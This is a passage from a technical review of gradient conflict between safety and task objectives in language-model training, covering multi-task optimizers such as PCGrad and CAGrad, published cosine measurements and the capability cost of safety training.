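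The table compares the methods on the original example, with $c = 0.5$ for CAGrad and with PCGrad's sum halved to make it an average. The last two columns give the first-order decrease in each loss per unit of step size.

| Update | Direction | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (1, 1.5) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| PCGrad | (1.05, 1.75) | 4.9 | 2.45 |
| CAGrad | (0.60, 2.31) | 4.1 | 4.0 |

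CAGrad slightly reduces progress on the task and doubles progress on safety. PCGrad hardly changes the balance between the two, because its correction depends on the angle between their gradients, which here is only slightly more than 90 degrees.

Liu and colleagues proved that, for $c$ below 1, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss has the same kind of guarantee, so any advantage of CAGrad must come from the path it takes or which stationary point it reaches. In a two-parameter test problem with steep valleys, gradient descent with Adam got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad did not. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks contain such valleys.

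### Tuned weights match the special optimizers

Two groups tested this in 2022 and reached similar conclusions. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other special optimizers with the simplest form of scalarization, a plain sum of the losses. They tuned each method separately and gave all of them standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the plain sum reached a test accuracy of 90.90% and PCGrad 90.93%, with confidence intervals of about ±0.1 points. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took under five minutes with the plain sum and nearly three hours with PCGrad.

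The Meta-World result also changed when Kurin and colleagues normalized the rewards differently, enlarged the store of past experience and regularized the agent. On the 10-task benchmark, the plain sum then did about as well as PCGrad. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and a run took 9 days, compared with 15 hours for the plain sum. Most of the advantage that Yu and colleagues found therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

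Kurin and colleagues think that the special optimizers work partly as regularizers, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. In their experiments, using information about which gradients conflicted brought no measurable benefit. An optimizer called GradDrop randomly masks gradient entries according to how much their signs differ across tasks. When the researchers masked entries at random regardless of sign, the results on CelebA were almost the same. Giving the tasks random weights at each step also worked as well as PCGrad, with an accuracy of 90.99% for the better of two versions.

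In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether any special optimizer could reach a trade-off that fixed task weights (scalarization) could not. They trained translation models from English into two languages at a time, keeping the models small so that the languages would interfere more. For each pair, they trained 54 models with scalarization, one for each combination of nine mixing ratios and six learning rates. The best of these formed a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one task without doing worse on the other. For French with Chinese and French with German, the results of every special optimizer fell on this front.

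Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have found gains. When they simulated tuning on a coarse grid of three learning rates, the choice of grid changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. An optimizer can therefore look significantly better over repeated seeds only because the grid suited the other optimizer poorly. The published CelebA results they compiled show how much such details matter. PCGrad's average error ranges from 8.69% to 10.01% across five papers, but in the four that report both methods, PCGrad and scalarization differ by at most 0.16 points. The 8.69% comes from Yu and colleagues, whose CelebA comparison included MGDA but not a plain sum of the losses.

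The extra computation could also go toward training a larger model. Computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training of the translation models from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained with scalarization, ran at about the same speed and did better on both languages.

The two groups disagree about whether equal weights are good enough, and later results favour tuning. In *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025), a network that learned three street-scene tasks with equal weights did 10.6% worse on average than separate networks, while the best of 20 weight settings did 1.4% better. However, tuning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of tasks. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) reduced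 the computation by training 12 models in parallel and repeatedly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. On DomainNet, which contains the same 345 object classes as photographs, sketches, paintings and other kinds of image, the weights found this way gave a small network an accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for both PCGrad and CAGrad. Neither algorithm was designed for one task across several kinds of image, which may explain part of the gap.

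### Whether the amount of conflict predicts the result

Gradient conflict might still be a useful warning sign even if removing it doesn't help. Royer and colleagues measured the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine similarity in each epoch. Models with a high share usually performed poorly, as they do early in training, but among runs with fewer conflicts the share did not correlate with performance. It also often rose towards the end of training while the loss was still falling.

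The late rise is expected, because the task gradients add up to zero at a minimum of the summed loss. With two tasks, they must then point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. Joint training that converges to a compromise therefore ends in complete conflict, however good the compromise is.

Royer and colleagues also found that learning rate and batch size changed the count much more than model width did, although model size clearly affected how much the tasks gained from joint training. In *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025), randomly switching between an image task and a video task from step to step drove the cosine between their gradients towards zero without any projection. A conflict score therefore depends on the training run as well as the tasks. One of the Royer team's results still supports using conflict as a rough guide. Quick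 line drawings conflicted unusually often with the other kinds of image in DomainNet, and they were also the outlier in performance when trained jointly.

Yang and colleagues compared 19 settings of the loss weights to find measurements that separate good weights from bad ones. Performance tended to be better when the tasks' gradients had similar lengths and their losses had similar sizes. The cosine between gradients did not distinguish the settings, partly because multiplying a loss by a weight changes the length of its gradient but not its direction. The result shows that a developer choosing the proportion of safety data needs to know the gradients' lengths, which the cosine leaves out. The cosine could still be useful for deciding which tasks to train together.

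The closest thing to a test of prediction comes from Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*. They took three of the CIFAR-100 tasks as targets and trained each with many random selections of the other tasks, in groups of 2 to 20. Changing the companions changed how much conflict the target experienced, measured as the cosine between its gradient and the combined gradient of the group. More conflict went with three properties that researchers have linked to poor generalization:

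- a sharper loss surface, on which small changes to the parameters raise the loss more;
- larger Fisher information early in training;
- more disagreement between the gradients of individual examples.

But the amount of conflict barely correlated with accuracy on test images. For fish classification, the companion tasks that caused the most conflict also produced the best accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues explain part of this by comparing joint and separate training when both had reached the same training loss. Their test results had often diverged within a few epochs, long before either run converged, so the effect of conflict on how far the training loss falls cannot by itself explain why some tasks gain and others lose. Sharpness does not explain it either. Joint training lowered accuracy on fruits and vegetables by 8.8 points and raised it on large herbivores by 3.9, but both tasks ended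 in sharper regions of the loss landscape than when trained alone.

This is limited evidence about forecasting, because Mueller and colleagues had only three target tasks and averaged the cosine over training rather than measuring it beforehand. Still, a score that doesn't track the outcome when computed during training is unlikely to do better when computed before it.

The link to sharpness may matter more for safety than it did for accuracy. Watts and colleagues found that a model forgets less during fine-tuning if its pretraining ended in a flatter region. If conflict during joint safety training leaves the model in a sharper region of the safety loss, later fine-tuning could destroy safe behaviour more easily, even if the model passes its safety tests at first. This is a hypothesis, since Mueller and colleagues did not study later fine-tuning, but researchers could test it with the same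 measurements.

### Conflict in language-model pretraining

Most of these experiments used small vision networks. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured cosines between task gradients while pretraining language models, treating each source of text as a task. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on text in six languages, and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosines started high and fell during training. Those between languages seldom went below −0.1 and were higher for related languages such as English and German. Those between kinds of English text stayed mostly positive.

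PCGrad performed about the same as ordinary mixing, as one would expect if gradients rarely conflicted. Li and colleagues gained more by changing the mixture during training based on the length and noise of each source's gradient. With this method, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on English and Hindi improved its average accuracy on later tests by 7.1% and reached the baseline's accuracy 1.9 times as fast.

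However, "seldom below −0.1" is a weaker claim than "seldom negative". In models of this size, −0.1 would be a strong relationship, yet PCGrad would remove only 1% of the gradients' squared length. PCGrad's lack of effect is therefore consistent with either no conflict or mild, persistent conflict.

The finding is also specific to pretraining. Every source of text in *PiKE* trains the same skill, predicting the next token, and grammar or factual knowledge learned from one source often helps with another. A refusal loss trains a particular behaviour that the instruction-following loss may penalise, so the low conflict between French and German text gives little reason to expect low conflict between refusing and helping.

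### The case for conflict-aware optimizers

The best argument for the special optimizers is mathematical. Some good compromises can't be reached with any fixed set of weights on the losses. Suppose training can produce three models. The first has a task loss of 0 and a safety loss of 1, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third is Pareto optimal, since neither of the others beats it on both losses. But with a weight of $w$ on the task loss and $1-w$ on the safety loss, the three totals are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so the third model never has the lowest total. A developer who wants both losses below 0.7 needs the third model but can't get it by adjusting $w$.

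*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that linear scalarization has this limitation in networks too small to fit every task, and gives the exact conditions under which scalarization can reach the whole front. In its experiments, special optimizers were better at finding balanced solutions. PCGrad could in principle stay at the third model, because it stops wherever two gradients exactly oppose each other, but this can also make it stop too early. *SIMS* (2026) repeats the warning about missed solutions but still favors a single combined objective, because storing a gradient for every task takes so much memory.

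The theory shows that unreachable compromises can exist, but not that they are common. Xin and colleagues found none in translation with any of the optimizers they tried, and Royer and colleagues did not see the problem in practice either. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025), which proposes a stricter form of projection, acknowledges that under ideal assumptions no method dominates the others and each suits a different preference between tasks. It argues for projection on the grounds that it is robust when those assumptions fail.

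Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning, so the case for methods that resolve gradient conflict is more open in reinforcement learning. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) argues that adding several rewards into one number hides the conflicts between them. Its method estimates the value of each reward term separately, computes a gradient for each, and applies PCGrad-style projections in order of priority. This order matters for safety training because a developer may want safety to win every conflict, whereas PCGrad treats all tasks alike. The method still needs to be compared with a tuned baseline, as the Meta-World results show.

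One recent result favours keeping examples with conflicting gradients in the training data. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) studies which unlabelled examples are worth labelling for a network with several tasks. Choosing examples by uncertainty alone gave a combined score of 0.076. Penalizing examples with strong gradient conflict, using the same optimizer, lowered the score to 0.059. Choosing high-conflict examples and training on them with PCGrad did better than either. The paper concludes that filtering out high-conflict examples discards informative data. This supports using PCGrad to learn from such examples, but weakens the case for treating conflict as a sign of bad data.

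### What carries over to safety training

The lesson about baselines applies most directly to safety training. Anyone who reports that projection protects safety, as Yi and colleagues do for SafeGrad, should compare it with ordinary training on a tuned mixture of the same safety and task data. Projection needs safety examples to compute the safety gradient, so if the baseline isn't trained on them, an improvement may come from the data rather than the projection. Both methods should also get the same number of tuning runs.

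Other findings are harder to apply to later fine-tuning, because multi-task learning trains on every loss at the same time. If one update harms a task, that task's gradient usually grows, and the next update corrects for the harm. Fine-tuning an aligned model on mathematics alone effectively sets the weight of the safety loss to zero, so no safety gradient makes that correction. Kurin and colleagues leave such sequential training outside their study. Their results therefore show only that joint training copes with conflict, not that conflict is harmless in later fine-tuning. Frequent conflict at the end of joint training also does not mean that a later stage will be dangerous, since any compromise between two losses ends with their gradients in conflict.

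Very unequal amounts of data create a different problem. The closest experiment is Xin and colleagues' work on French and Romanian, for which they had about 41 million and 610,000 examples, a ratio of 67 to 1. A set of 3,000 refusals beside 200,000 ordinary instructions would have the same ratio. On test data the trade-off between the two languages disappeared, because one scalarized mixture, with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7, was best for both. The special optimizers ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. The results depended on how strongly the training regularized the small dataset, which a cosine between gradients does not measure. A model trained on a few thousand safety examples could likewise memorize its refusals while showing little gradient conflict.

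Safety training also requires opposite responses to similar prompts, which multi-task benchmarks mostly avoid. Networks trained on those benchmarks usually have a separate output layer for each task or receive a label that identifies the task. A chat model has to tell from the wording alone that it should help someone kill a computer process but refuse to help them kill a person.

A simple model shows the effect on the gradients. Suppose a network represents the harmless prompt as (1, −0.1) and the harmful one as (1, 0.1), and a single layer turns the representation into a probability of refusing, currently 0.5 for both. With the standard classification loss, the gradients are (0.5, −0.05) for helping with the first prompt and (−0.5, −0.05) for refusing the second. Their cosine is −0.98, even though one setting of the layer can answer both prompts correctly. Their sum is (0, −0.1), which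 already points along the one feature that separates the prompts. PCGrad nearly doubles the length of this sum without changing its direction. The gradients conflict strongly here because the prompts are similar, and training resolves the conflict as the network learns to tell them apart.

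## How strongly safety and task gradients oppose each other in language models

In the two-prompt example, the gradients for helping and for refusing had a cosine of −0.98. Cosines measured in language models are much closer to zero, ranging from about −0.3 to +0.5 under the usual convention that negative values mean conflict. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measured them.

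### Conflict grows with the share of harmful data

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the user-task gradient and the safety gradient while varying the share of harmful examples in the user's data. Each harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. The safety data paired harmful requests with safe answers such as refusals.

| Harmful share of user data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
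|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The two end points contain most of the information in the table. If the gradients on purely harmless and purely harmful data were perpendicular and equally long, mixing them would give cosines of −0.03, −0.10 and −0.15 at the three intermediate ratios, close to what Yi and colleagues report. The table therefore shows that harmful data conflict with safety training and harmless data do not. The conflict with harmful data is almost inevitable, because the two losses reward opposite answers to the same kind of request. The small size of the cosine, only −0.16, is more surprising. The value for harmless data matters more for forecasting, because that is where developers most need a warning, but a cosine of 0.02 does not provide one.

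By default, Yi and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 and a batch size of 10 to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter chat model from Google, on 1,000 examples of SST2, a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative. In that setup, after plain fine-tuning on data with 5% harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful prompts. Interpolating between the first two columns of the table gives a cosine very close to zero at that ratio.

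The paper does not state at which checkpoint the cosines were taken, how many batches they average over, or which of its two safety losses they use. The choice of loss matters a great deal. One candidate is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on safe answers. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's output distribution and the current model's on the safety prompts. Fine-tuning starts at the original model, where the KL loss is zero and so is its gradient. After one small step down the task loss, its gradient is about $-\eta F g_t$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix on the safety prompts, and its inner product with the task gradient is

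$$g_t \cdot g_s \approx -\eta\, g_t^\top F g_t \le 0.$$

A KL safety loss conflicts with almost any task as soon as training begins, because it penalizes every departure from the original outputs. The positive value for harmless data fits the cross-entropy loss better than the KL loss, but readers should not have to infer this.

### A conflict of about −0.3 on ordinary instructions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, found a much stronger relation when they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a harmless instruction set. They report a cosine above 0.3 across many layers and epochs, but they compare the direction that lowers the task loss, $-g_t$, with the direction that raises the safety loss, $+g_s$. Under the usual convention, which compares $g_t$ with $g_s$, the sign flips and the cosine is below −0.3.

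Their safety loss is also unlike either of the losses in Yi and colleagues' paper. It is contrastive:

$$L_s = L(\text{safe answers}) - L(\text{harmful answers}).$$

A task step can raise the contrastive loss, which is the loss on safe answers minus the loss on harmful answers, while making safe answers more likely. Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0), the gradient of the loss on safe answers is (1, 2), and the gradient of the loss on harmful answers is (3, 1). A gradient step on the task loss lowers both of the other losses, but it lowers the loss on harmful answers three times as fast. The contrastive gradient is (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1), and its cosine with the task gradient is −0.89. If the safety loss used only safe answers, the cosine would be +0.45.

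Wu and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers fell while they trained on Alpaca. This is plausible, since Alpaca teaches a model to do what the user asks, and a model that gives a harmful answer is also doing what the user asks. A fall in that loss could produce the negative cosine even if there is no opposition between Alpaca and refusals.

The contrastive loss may still be the better measure of danger, because a model becomes less safe when harmful answers gain probability relative to refusals, even if refusals gain a little too. But the −0.3 and the 0.02 measure different things, so they do not show that Alpaca is more dangerous than SST2. Wu and colleagues also report their result as a threshold and do not give an average over layers or the share of layers that fall short of it.

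### Frequent conflict and low-rank gradients

How often two gradients conflict is separate from how strongly they conflict. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) observed negative inner products in "a large fraction" of steps when fine-tuning a Llama model on SST2. They give no exact share in the text, so the phrase is hard to interpret, because two unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product about half the time.

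The share of batches with a negative cosine can reveal a conflict that the average cosine barely shows. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, applied DPO to Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. They compared the gradients of the two abilities on 200 batches of one preference pair each. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the average cosine was −0.0001 and 47.5% of batches had a negative cosine, as one would expect from unrelated gradients. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the average was still only −0.003, but 79.8% of batches had a negative cosine. That is far too many to be chance, so the smaller model had a weak but consistent conflict.

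Gao and colleagues also use an unusual safety loss, the sum of three terms: an ordinary refusal loss, the same loss with the neurons that best identify harmful prompts switched off, and a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs with and without those neurons. Switching the neurons off probably makes the model worse at refusing, which would keep the safety gradient large even in a model that normally refuses everything. Task gradients may therefore conflict less often with ordinary refusal training than with this loss.

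*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that task gradients spread over a much broader one, and that the two subspaces are "often negatively correlated". That phrase gives the sign and frequency of the correlation but, like "a large fraction", not its size. The paper also reports that a single example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

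*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, gives figures for the low-rank part. They took the gradient of a refusal example and applied a singular value decomposition, which splits the gradient of each weight matrix into simple components ordered by size. A matrix 4,096 wide could have 4,096 components, but the 20 largest held 86% of the gradient's squared length in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral-7B and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B.

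Some of this concentration occurs regardless of a text's content, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one component per token. A 50-token example therefore has at most 50 components. The listed values cover only safety gradients. Comparing them with task gradients from texts of the same length would show how much of the concentration is specific to safety.

The overlap between examples is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the output-side directions of one refusal's gradient with those of the average gradient over their safety set, and found overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. How far these exceed chance depends on how many directions of the average gradient they kept. If they kept $m$ out of 4,096, an unrelated example would score about $m/4096$, which is 0.005 for 20 directions and 0.49 for 2,000.

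Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. The subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. These findings are compatible with the low-rank result, since a small set of directions can matter to both safety and everything else, but they are evidence against the idea that the safety and task subspaces generally oppose each other. If the subspaces overlap, the same directions could conflict with one task and agree with another.

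### Helpfulness against harmlessness in preference training

Preference training allows a more direct comparison, because some datasets rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the earlier objective's gradient on a fixed batch and tracked the reward margin, which measures how much more the model favours preferred answers over rejected ones than the original model did. The table shows three of their four datasets.

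| Dataset and training order | Cosine in second stage | Change in earlier objective's margin | Change in new objective's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.004 | −0.218 | +0.791 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | −0.007 | −0.503 | +0.971 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.003 | +2.859 | +0.814 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | +0.028 | +0.608 | +11.866 |
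| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | +0.004 | +6.919 | +6.101 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | −0.001 | +7.783 | +9.593 |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin gained in the first stage, yet the gradient cosine was only −0.007. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports direct gradient opposition as the main cause of forgetting. They instead suggest drift, unequal signal strength and lack of exposure to the earlier data as causes.

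The UltraFeedback rows make that conclusion doubtful. Training on honesty raised the instruction-following margin by 6.9, more than it raised the honesty margin, yet the cosine was only 0.004. If the gradients were equally long, the first-order formula would predict an instruction-following gain less than 1% as large as the honesty gain. This comparison is rough because margins are not losses. But if the cosine can be near zero when one objective clearly helps another, a near-zero cosine on HH-RLHF does not rule out that one objective hurts another there. Bhandari and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because it covers only LoRA parameters and a fixed reference batch, with five to eight logged steps per run.

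Their gradient comparisons also start only after the first training stage. On HH-RLHF, training the original model for harmlessness in that stage raised its harmlessness margin by 0.925 but lowered its helpfulness margin by 0.508. The comparisons therefore don't cover any gradient conflict that may have contributed to this drop in helpfulness.

A measurement on UltraFeedback at the start of training gave a very different result. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) computed DPO gradients for four values: instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They used the untrained starting model and only its attention projections, and averaged the gradients over 128 preference pairs per value. The average cosine between values was +0.51. Harmlessness was not one of the four, so this doesn't measure conflict between safety and helpfulness, but it shows how much two measurements on the same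 dataset can differ.

Kim and Lee nonetheless motivate their method by conflict, because the gradients disagreed in sign on about 71% of coordinates. If that figure counts every coordinate where the four signs were not all the same, it is lower than the 87.5% expected from unrelated gradients, since four random signs all match only one time in eight.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares the total weight changes for helpfulness and harmlessness instead of gradients. It finds moderate positive cosines between them, and mild trade-offs when the two changes are scaled up or down. A total weight change adds up hundreds of training steps, so much of the noise in single batches cancels.

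### Why the values disagree

Put side by side on the usual convention, the values come from quite different comparisons:

| Study | Gradients compared | Parameters | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | SST2 and safe answers | LoRA training | 0.02 |
| Yi and colleagues | Harmful answers and safe answers | LoRA training | −0.16 |
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca and contrastive safety loss | All, by layer | Below −0.3 in many layers |
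| Bhandari and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness, second DPO stage | LoRA | −0.007 to +0.028 |
| Kim and Lee | Four preference values, before training | Attention projections | +0.51 on average |

**Batch size** is probably the most underrated difference. Noise from sampling shrinks a measured cosine, and the cosine between two separate batches of the same objective shows by how much. Call this $r_t$ for the task and $r_s$ for safety. If the noise in the batches is independent, then

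$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_t\, r_s}.$$

Rao and Rachuri measured an average cosine of 0.040 between two batches of image questions and 0.006 between two batches of image generation. The shrinking factor is therefore about 0.015, so a true conflict of −0.3 would have appeared as roughly −0.005. They could easily have detected that with 200 batches and a spread of 0.0029 between them, so their claim that the two gradients are unrelated in the larger model is well supported.

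Bhandari and colleagues compare their cosines with zero, not with the cosine between gradients from two batches for the same objective. If that same-objective cosine were 0.02, the −0.007 on HH-RLHF would correspond to a true cosine of −0.35 between the two objectives. If it were 0.5, the true cosine would be about −0.01. We can't tell from the published numbers which case applies.

Averaging over steps can also hide conflict. *ORPG* (2026), which trains language models on several rewards at once, notes that a step can have a positive average cosine and still contain individual updates that conflict. A single number for a whole run, such as each entry in Yi and colleagues' table, cannot show whether the gradients opposed each other mildly throughout or strongly for a short time.

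The measured conflict depends on the checkpoint. The safety gradient is small and noisy in a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests, but it grows once refusals start to fail. A measurement taken before training can therefore differ in both sign and size from an average over training.

The result also depends on which parameters are included. The cosine over a whole model is a weighted sum of the cosines in its layers, and the weights add up to less than one whenever the two gradients concentrate in different layers. Suppose a model has two layers, each with a cosine of −0.3. If the task gradient has length 3 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and the safety gradient has length 1 and 3, the cosine over the whole model is −0.18. Wu and colleagues' layer-by-layer result may therefore overstate the conflict over the whole model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026)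 scores single attention heads, on a scale where perpendicular gradients score 0.5 instead of 0.

With LoRA, the cosine between the safety and task gradients can change even when the model's function doesn't. Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged, but it halves the gradient for $B$ and doubles the gradient for $A$. If the safety and task gradients agree on $B$ and conflict on $A$, this rescaling can turn a positive cosine negative.

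The choice of prompts in the safety data may have the largest effect on how strongly the gradients conflict. In the two-prompt example, the task gradient for helping with the harmless prompt was (0.5, −0.05) and the safety gradient for refusing the harmful one was (−0.5, −0.05). Adding the harmless prompt, with a helpful answer, to the safety data changes the average safety gradient to (0, −0.05) and raises its cosine with the task gradient from −0.98 to +0.10. Training on only harmful prompts partly rewards refusing everything, which conflicts with training on any set of ordinary instructions. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* leaves out harmless instructions to isolate refusal. This is reasonable for locating refusal in a network, but it will tend to exaggerate how much task training conflicts with a safety policy that also asks the model to help with harmless requests.

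Finally, some processing steps can make cosines negative even when the gradients don't conflict. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the gradients of 400 examples of insecure code with those of 400 examples from an aligned dataset, using only the last attention projection. It then subtracts each column's average from the table of cosines. If examples of the same kind had a cosine of 0.5 and examples of different kinds had a cosine of 0.3, the column average would be about 0.4, and the subtraction would turn the 0.3 into −0.1, even though training on either kind would still help with the other.

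### Why the usual chance level is too lenient

Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine with a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If one direction is taken as an axis, the cosine is one entry of the other direction's unit vector, whose $n$ squared entries add up to 1 and so average $1/n$. The typical magnitude is about 0.00001 for seven billion parameters and 0.0001 for the 83,886,080 LoRA parameters in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, so even their cosine of −0.007 is more than 60 times the chance level in magnitude.

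Nearly every published cosine is significant by this standard, which is a reason to doubt the standard. Springer and colleagues concluded that real updates do not point in random directions.

Gradients that share a few directions have fewer ways to differ, so unrelated ones produce larger cosines. For a single weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the chance level depends on what the gradients have in common:

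| Shared by both gradients | Numbers free to vary | Typical cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16,777,216 | 0.0002 |
| The same 20 output directions | 81,920 | 0.0035 |
| The same 20 output and 20 input directions | 400 | 0.05 |

Yi and colleagues report a cosine of −0.05 for 25% harmful data, which would be unremarkable in that matrix if the last row applied. The overlaps reported in *Safety at One Shot* make the second row plausible for pairs of safety gradients, but they compare only output directions. Applying any row to a safety gradient and a task gradient requires measuring how much the two overlap. If the task gradient barely enters the safety subspace, the chance level stays close to that in the first row.

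Focusing on a few important parameters has a similar drawback. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compares gradients with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, using only the 1,000 parameters that alignment changed most. In one weight matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. But reducing the comparison from about 393,000 parameters to 1,000 also raised the level expected by chance from 0.0016 to 0.032, so the cosine went from about 18 times the chance level to less than four times.

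Shared directions can also shift the baseline cosine away from zero. Any two sets of chat data may push a model towards the same formatting and common words, which would give their gradients a positive cosine that has nothing to do with safety. If unrelated text had a cosine of 0.05 with the safety gradient, the 0.02 for harmless SST2 data would be below the baseline. Measuring this baseline requires a control with unrelated text, because a formula based on $n$ can't account for shared directions.

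### What a measurement should report

Rao and Rachuri come closest to a good standard, although their subject is images and not safety. They report the number of batches, the spread, the share of negative values and the same-task cosines. They also report gradient lengths, and found that the image-generation gradient was about 14 times as long as the other. For safety and task gradients, the minimum is:

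- the prompts and answers behind each gradient, including whether the safety data contain harmless prompts;
- the exact losses and the sign of each vector, and whether the loss sums or averages over tokens;
- the checkpoint, and whether the value comes from one moment or an average over training;
- the layers and the number of parameters, with LoRA matrices kept apart from full weights;
- the batch size, the number of separate batches, the mean, the spread and the share of negative values;
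- the lengths of both gradients;
- the cosine between separate batches of the same objective, and between the safety gradient and unrelated text.

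## Does conflict forecast the capability lost to safety training?

Safety training can leave a model's capability score unchanged or reduce it by up to about two thirds, so a reliable forecast would be useful. Most research on gradients and the alignment tax tries to reduce this loss, and much less tries to predict it.

### How large the tax is

The biggest losses are in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, lost 7 points of average accuracy after training on SafeChain, whose safety examples contain full chains of thought. It lost 31 points after training on DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short, fixed line of reasoning and then a refusal. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the smaller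 s1.1-7B on sets of about 1,000 examples. Training on DirectRefusal raised the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely from 38.3% to 99.5%, but cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%.

Two other papers reported smaller losses. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety methods on small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary chat models. Both used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the average for that prompt.

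| Study | Model | Safety training | General score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 |
| *SAVeR²* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| *SAVeR²* | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GRPO with a safety reward | 73.4 | 72.5 |
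| Niu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO on safety labels | 43.6 | 38.9 |
| Niu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO on safety labels | 58.9 | 58.5 |

Each study averages different benchmarks, so the table is mainly useful for the drop within each row. But STAR-1 appears in two of the studies, and both tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 27.1 points and the DeepSeek model's by 2.4. The starting models differed, the training settings may have differed too, and Xie and colleagues cut answers off at 5,000 tokens, which lowers the score of a model that reasons at length. In any case, the safety data alone do not determine the capability loss, so a forecast has to take the particular model into account as well.

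Xie and colleagues suspect that the tax has a different cause. Safety answers usually come from another model, and training on such unfamiliar text may pull the model away from its own way of reasoning. To test this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite each safety example in its own words and then trained it as before. Accuracy after DirectRefusal was 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and safety was still 96.3%. Both versions of the data taught the model to refuse the same harmful requests, so a conflict between the goals of refusing and reasoning can't account for the 30-point difference.

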